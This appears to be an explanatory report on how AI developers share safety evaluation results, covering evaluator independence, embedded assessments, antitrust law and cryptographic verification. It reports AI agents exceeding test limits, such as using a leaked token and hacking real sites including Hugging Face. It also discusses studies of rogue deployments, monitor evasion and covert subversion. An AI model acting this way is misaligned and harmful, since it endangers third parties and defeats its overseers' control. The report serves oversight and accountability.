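Results can also reveal trade secrets. A full log may show how a model reasons or which tools the developer has built for it, and competitors can learn about an unreleased model from its test results. Some details are dangerous for anyone to have, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. A developer may therefore have good reasons to withhold results, but outsiders can find it hard to distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

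Giving outsiders access to a model has its own risks, especially when they test it with its safeguards lowered. In August, OpenAI (2026) described two such cases, both from a hacking test that the UK's AISI started on 25 July. AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, but the agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond that limit. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In one of the two, Sol used an access token that the other company's agent had left in public view. In the other, it put attack code on a server reachable from the internet, but the set-up didn't work.

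The other case involved Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI. Its test was meant to run without internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. OpenAI says it will review how it handles outside requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Stricter handling would reduce the risk but could make the most revealing tests harder to run.

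#### What makes sharing worthwhile

A developer benefits most from results that it couldn't have produced itself. If a rival discovers a jailbreak that works on many models, the warning may help the recipient far more than it disadvantages the sender. The benefit is smaller when both companies run similar tests. OpenAI's benefit from the 2025 exchange may have been modest for this reason. Companies don't consider benefits to the public unless customers, investors or governments reward them for sharing.

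Reputation is one such reward. Stelling and colleagues expect that public scores can push companies to improve, particularly if reputation affects recruitment or dealings with regulators. They scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so competitors had already shown that higher scores were feasible.

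They also found that learning a rival's model is dangerous may make it easier for a company to justify releasing a dangerous model too. Several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to competitors' models. Sharing could therefore weaken standards across the industry, even if every shared result were accurate.

Personal relations may affect how much weight companies put on future rounds. Fortune (2026) described a feud between the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had refused to hold hands for a group photo at a summit. Still, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said in September 2026 that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

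### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access to Claude

The August 2025 dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI shows how commercial rivalry can get in the way of safety testing. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train competing models or reverse engineer the service. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic accused OpenAI of directly violating these terms and cut off OpenAI's access to Claude.

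The Decoder, summarising a WIRED story, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and safety topics such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch.

OpenAI answered that it is industry standard to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. Its communications chief, Hannah Wong, called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Nulty said that Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

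Both companies said the withdrawal of access was unrelated to their joint exercise, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The tests were already over by then and the companies still published the results, which is consistent with their account. No public evidence shows that either company withdrew access in response to an unwelcome finding.

OpenAI could use the same answers from Claude to study Claude's safety and to find out where GPT-5 needed to improve. Anthropic could not easily separate the two uses, and any company that grants access to a rival must expect some of both. Anthropic's promise of continued access for safety evaluations kept the commercial dispute from ending all cooperation, but apparently left Anthropic to decide what counts as a safety evaluation. Agreeing on the permitted uses in advance would leave less room for such disputes.

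### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement of this kind. In March 2025, its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from the most advanced models. The members taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

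- Vulnerabilities: weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak.
- Threats: attempts to steal or manipulate a model, including who may be behind them and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance in biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. For example, a company may use a rival's jailbreak to strengthen its own safeguards or design a safety evaluation, but not for purposes unrelated to safety and security. In the repeated game, these limits lower c because sharers have less reason to fear helping a competitor's product. The narrow scope also keeps b high because the information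 goes to the teams working on safety and security.

The Forum wants to keep this voluntary exchange separate from incident reporting, where a company formally notifies a public authority of a serious event. If telling other members about a near miss triggered a legal duty to report it, companies would have a reason to stay silent. Because of this separation, however, governments may not hear about early warnings.

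The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that, after a year, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and it planned to try sharing with leading AI companies outside the Forum. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but it publishes no figures on how much each member contributes or withholds.

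A commenter on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces it. The secrecy probably encourages members to share more with each other. But an agreement that lets six companies warn each other privately does little to help the public judge their models, which was the reason given for sharing.

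### What competition law allows

Competition law may also restrict what rivals share with each other, because they could use the information to coordinate prices or hold back products. In the United States, courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps. The law has no general ban on sharing safety information, but companies have had little recent guidance on the limits.

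In 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, according to the lawyer Jeffrey Amato. The guidelines had described some "safety zones" for businesses. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the agencies had also withdrawn health care statements that protected certain exchanges of information. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

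The closest model is the agencies' 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, which said that well-designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This meant information such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it, not prices, output, customers, costs or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same distinction to AI. Sharing vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques resembles the cybersecurity case, while discussing model capabilities, training investment or release dates carries more antitrust risk.

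Some evaluation results are more commercially sensitive than others. A jailbreak that works on a released model is much like a cyber threat. The 2025 exchange also looks fairly safe to share commercially, because it covered models that anyone could already use. An unreleased model's hacking score is more sensitive, since it reveals what a competitor is about to sell. Two developers could reduce this risk by giving such results to an outside evaluator that doesn't pass either company's plans on to the other.

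Most of the legal debate in 2026 was about a more ambitious idea, that companies would agree to slow down AI development. Amodei called for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson suspected them of trying to keep out new competitors. Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

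Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Bloomberg's source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) also wrote, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether it survived the later negotiations.

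Officials have suggested that companies don't need to wait for Congress. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can also ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Most of the experts whose views appeared in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favoured this kind of guidance over an antitrust exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

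Another expert doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that defence. The decision is a more obvious obstacle to an agreed slowdown than to an exchange of test results, which needn't restrict what anyone sells.

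Companies may still withhold results because they are unsure of the law. An essay in Lawfare argues that real and perceived antitrust risks discourage AI companies from working together on safety. Guidance from the federal agencies would remove only part of the risk. It tells companies how the agencies intend to act, and a court may find it persuasive, but states and private competitors could still sue.

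## Who controls what an outside evaluator reports

A developer may let in an outside evaluator who could publish a bad result the developer would rather keep quiet. This helps readers only if the evaluator is free to report what it finds, which is the fourth premise of the argument for sharing. A developer can restrict that freedom without asking anyone to lie, by paying the evaluator, limiting what the evaluator sees, narrowing the questions or editing the report.

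### Four parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on money, access, choice of method and editorial control. It can be independent in one of these respects but not the others. For example, it may take no money from a developer but need the developer's permission for every document it reads.

The most familiar concern is that money will influence what an evaluator reports. OpenAI's policy of never tying an assessor's payment to the result removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

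The best-known dispute over money concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred difficult maths problems that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch did not say so publicly until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

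Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the institute should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back to check OpenAI's scores. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%. OpenAI had announced about 25% for an earlier version in a more generous set-up.

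OpenAI's money therefore doesn't seem to have stopped Epoch from publishing an awkward score. The secrecy clause did more harm, because readers couldn't allow for a conflict of interest they didn't know about.

Access includes time as well as models, documents and staff, because even an evaluator who may read everything will miss things in a few days. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI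 agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

It is easier for a developer to let outside evaluators choose their own methods. OpenAI describes its earlier work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the teams apply their own methods. This freedom matters less if the developer has already chosen the question or the material.

Editorial control is the hardest part for readers to check, because they can't see findings that were left out of the report. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's feedback. The two evaluators said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that how they drafted and redacted the report reflected a worry that developers might stop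 inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

### METR examines four companies

This worry also influenced the main hub assessment to date, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

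METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval.

The report examines whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR organised its evidence into means (which harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them).

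METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

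One of METR's arguments for this conclusion is that the companies' best models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitoring what they write is likely to work. METR based this partly on information about the models' architecture, which companies guard closely. METR says the depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

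The assessment also covers whole companies instead of single models, so METR can repeat it without waiting for a model release. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

#### What METR left out

METR openly acknowledges the compromises it made, including letting any company leave the pilot silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers see four companies named, but can't tell whether another joined and left after seeing a draft of its private report. If one did, the remaining results may be better than those left out.

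The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. It left some interesting supporting details out of the report without noting the omission. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft and then made minor edits for accuracy or added information they had supplied.

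METR needs good relations with the companies, and says this affected smaller decisions too. It objected to a redaction only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

A hub assessment loses much of its value when it avoids comparisons. METR examined all four companies in the same month with one framework, so it could say better than almost anyone which company monitored its agents best. But a company that expected to come last might not have joined if METR had planned to compare them.

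METR depends on donors and did not seek approval for its conclusions, but it still held back. A reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." A developer that can end an evaluator's access at will has some of the influence of a paying client.

These compromises all favour the companies. When METR reports a problem, readers can take it seriously, because METR had strong reason to be cautious about including it. Readers have less reason to assume that METR reported every problem it found. The compromises did not prevent METR from publishing a central finding that is unflattering to all four companies.

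### What developers promised and evaluators demanded

In September 2026, developers promised more than METR had received in its pilot. Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have editorial independence, according to Reuters. Altman also promised "employee-like access". The White House pledge later that month did not specify how outside evaluation should work.

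OpenAI then set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives a developer time to fix problems an assessor finds before the findings are published.

The evaluators had published their own terms on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) began with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and asks for five things:

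- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter.
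- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter allows only temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. It does not require evaluators to work for free. The funding condition addresses a problem that free work can't solve, since an evaluator that takes no fee may still lose donors or access after a hostile report.

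#### The contract talks

The companies' first contract proposals did not meet these conditions. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that outsiders working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. Three days later, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

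Both companies qualified this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted confidential information removed but did not want approval rights over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so what the evaluator could publish would depend partly on who decides what is confidential.

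The negotiators also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would protect trade secrets but make the evaluators' reports harder to compare. If METR could work only at Anthropic and Apollo only at OpenAI, readers would have two reports based on different tests and standards. One evaluator might call a monitoring system adequate when the other would have called it weak.

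By November, METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any bar apparently did not apply to METR as a whole. A bar on individual staff would do much less harm, because two teams from the same organisation could still use the same tests and written criteria and compare their scores without exchanging details of either company's systems.

#### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see this information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

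METR's six-member team received company computers, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval.

Not every evaluator gets these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. In October, METR was the only evaluator at the top level.

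Giving more freedom to evaluators who have reliably kept secrets makes some sense. But Anthropic decides who gets that freedom, so an evaluator that wants it has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. Published criteria for granting it would reduce this risk.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring its models. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, says they were involved in investigating the Hugging Face hack.

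OpenAI said its own investigation confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. In a memo to staff, a research executive wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

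The researchers were accused of sharing information with an outside AI safety organisation. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their response that they had coordinated their dealings with outsiders with board members and senior executives, and had followed the working norms of the time. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new OpenAI models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Wang said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told an executive. The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop its plans for embedded evaluators.

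Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers may have believed they had permission that the company thinks they lacked. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but it does not ask for the same protection for employees who speak to them.

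### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI went ahead with embedded evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, sets out protocols for its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

#### Apollo tests four claims

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its question is whether models could secretly work against their developer, which it calls subversion. The blogger thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives them as follows:

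1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Starting from claims makes missing answers easier to notice than running a set of tests and reporting whatever comes out, because everyone knows in advance which questions Apollo should answer. Apollo also plans to list the questions it could not assess.

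The claims depend on each other. If OpenAI couldn't detect a model's reasoning about subversion, the absence of known attempts would be weak evidence that none had occurred. If training had rewarded subversion, a model might have learned to behave well in tests. A report that supports only the second and third claims would therefore be much less reassuring than it sounds.

Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but an employee's warning about an undocumented practice may reach the public only if OpenAI confirms it.

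OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, as Mother Jones notes. If another employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would make it very hard for an employee to report a problem in confidence.

#### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

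METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and read monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access it agrees on with OpenAI. Mother Jones found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement that describes the scope as narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

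Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know about some of the gaps.

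This matters because OpenAI selects the tests that Transluce reviews. Suppose OpenAI had 40 alignment tests, 30 of them sound, and showed Transluce ten. A random ten would include about seven or eight sound ones, but OpenAI could pick ten that were all sound. Transluce could then judge every test correctly and still leave readers with too good an impression of the whole set. A published list of refused requests would help readers notice this kind of selection.

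Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, had signed the September letter calling for access like that of privileged employees, but Transluce says the access in its pilot is not comparable to an employee's. It apparently decided that limited initial access was better than none, and it hopes for broader access in early 2027.

Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping with training may well make models safer, but it differs from providing a public assessment. An evaluator that advises on training may also have to judge the results of its own advice.

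#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics say the November terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show what employees worried about before anyone wrote an official document. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's criticism rests mostly on terms that the evaluators published themselves.

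OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and with credible evaluators, but he agrees that they do not meet Altman's commitment. The evaluators' descriptions support that view.

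### Good reasons to redact

Developers have good reasons to keep some information out of public reports. A detailed account of the weaknesses in a monitoring system would help attackers until the developer fixed them. It might also end up in the training data of the models that the system is meant to monitor. Customers' data belongs to the customers. A company that reveals its lawyers' advice may lose the legal protection for that advice in court. This is a practical concern for OpenAI because California sued it in November, according to ITPro.

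Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and important for safety. With the architecture information in METR's report, for example, a competitor would like to know how the models work, and readers need to know whether the models can reason without writing anything down. METR published its conclusion and left out the details. Readers learned what they needed but had to trust METR's conclusion, which is easier if METR was free to reach the opposite one.

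Giving a company time to fix a problem also has a good precedent. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days before they publish, because publication would help someone exploit the flaw. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that the company ignored its own safety policy, where a delay mainly benefits the company.

### How to limit the developer's control

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to state that the developer removed something. The agreements of 2026 vary widely on this point.

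| Assessment | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February to March | Any non-public fact about itself | METR mentioned only redactions it judged highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details in the summary | They could not disclose redactions independently |
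| METR at Anthropic, from October | Narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some architecture details | METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks them justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

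The summer pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system was the most restrictive. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and the public got the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

An evaluator can disclose redactions without revealing what was removed, and this places little burden on the developer. The disclosure is most useful if the evaluator marks every redaction and gives its category and its effect on the conclusion, because removing two customer names is very different from removing the evidence for the main finding. If the evaluator mentions only the redactions it considers important, readers can't tell whether a report with no marked redactions is complete.

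Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish those results. Readers will know about this restriction, but they won't learn whether the internal model behaved worse than the released ones. The restriction covers the results that are hardest to get elsewhere, since outsiders can test released models without an embedded team.

A neutral arbiter could help in these cases by reading the unredacted report and deciding whether the developer's reasons for a redaction were good enough, without making the material public. Transluce's agreement comes close to this in some respects. Transluce can take a disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the full findings. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of the foundation's own governance, and its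 members may care about OpenAI's reputation more than an outsider would.

An arbiter with no ties to the company would need technical knowledge, secure facilities and funding. If developers paid it, it would again depend on them for money. A government institute could take on the role, but it would need the developer's consent unless a law required audits. According to UA.News, Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in large banks. Unlike bank inspectors, who have legal powers, METR can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

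A developer avoids many disputes by fixing and publishing its terms in advance. It has to name the permitted reasons for redaction before it knows the findings, so it can't invent a new one to suppress an embarrassing result. Publishing the terms also lets evaluators see what others have obtained, which makes it harder for a developer to favour whoever accepts the weakest terms. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and if others do the same, readers can compare those conditions.

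How well fixed terms work depends on their wording. In Transluce's agreement, "other non-public information" could cover almost everything that an embedded evaluator learns. Anthropic's categories for METR are narrower, which leaves fewer disputes for an arbiter to settle. The Forum's time limit would also help. Trade secrets lose value as models age, and readers can check the evaluator's reasoning once a redaction expires after a year or two.

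The most practical arrangement seems to be a short published list of grounds for redaction, a mark wherever the developer redacts something on those grounds, and an arbiter for the few remaining disputes. The list should also cover what happens if either side ends the assessment early. The companies working with METR could withdraw without saying so publicly, but a public notice that an assessment had begun would have made their withdrawal visible.

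## Checking a result without seeing the model or the test

Even an evaluator with full editorial control can make a mistake or invent a score, and a developer can supply a different model from the one it named. The fifth premise of the argument for sharing is that readers can check the result. They could do so by rerunning the test, but that takes both the model and the test, and often neither party will release its part. Developers keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret because competitors could copy them, and evaluators keep their tasks secret because leaked tasks may end up in training data. Testing through the developer's API keeps the weights secret but gives the developer every task.

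Suppose that in the program-repair test, the evaluator won't reveal its 100 programs and the developer won't reveal the model's weights. A bank wants to know whether the model really repaired 83 of the programs. Three tools from cryptography can help.

### Commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find a second file with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the publisher to that file without revealing it.

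In the example, the developer publishes the hash of its weights on 1 March. The next day, the evaluator publishes the hash of a file that contains the programs, the harness and the grader. It then runs the test and reports a score of 83. A year later, it retires the test and releases the file. The bank hashes the file, finds that the result matches the published hash, and knows that the evaluator didn't swap hard programs for easy ones after seeing the score. The developer also couldn't have adjusted the model to any programs it saw later, because it had committed to its weights first.

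Short files need extra protection. If the evaluator published the hash of the score alone, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Commitments take almost no effort, but they don't show that anyone ran the test. The evaluator could publish its hash and make up the 83. The bank also can't check the developer's hash, since the developer will never release the weights.

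### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash. The signed hash is called an attestation.

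The evaluation would then run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software for the test and check that it can't send the weights or the programs anywhere else.
2. One of them starts the enclave, and both compare its attestation with the hash of the agreed software.
3. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its programs, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
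4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement with the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score.
5. The enclave shuts down and its memory keys disappear.

The bank checks the signature and compares the two hashes with those published in March. If it trusts the chip and the software, it knows that this model scored 83 on this test without having seen either.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a system built on Amazon's cloud. The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second instead of 202. The reported cost of 21.7 times GPU inference is for an ordinary processor, not the enclave. By the same price list, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000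 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a factor of about 48. If each of the 100 programs used its full budget of 50,000 tokens, the test would take about a month in this enclave and cost $290, compared with seven hours and $6 on the GPU.

The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text each version could take in. A valid attestation for the compressed model would therefore have understated what the full model can do.

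Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which removes most of the slowdown. For a Llama model of the same size, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured slowdowns of about 1 to 3% on well-configured systems, including 1.5% for a model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs. Standard software often lost 30 to 40% of its speed. The calculations hardly slow down, but every command to the GPU travels through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one simulation, each step of text generation required 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long with encryption. When the researchers bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Both researchers work for a company in this business, Confidential.ai, and they measured speed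 but did not test whether the protection holds.

#### Google's pilot

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AISI tested an enclave with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. The trial used PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, which acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that it didn't protect anything confidential.

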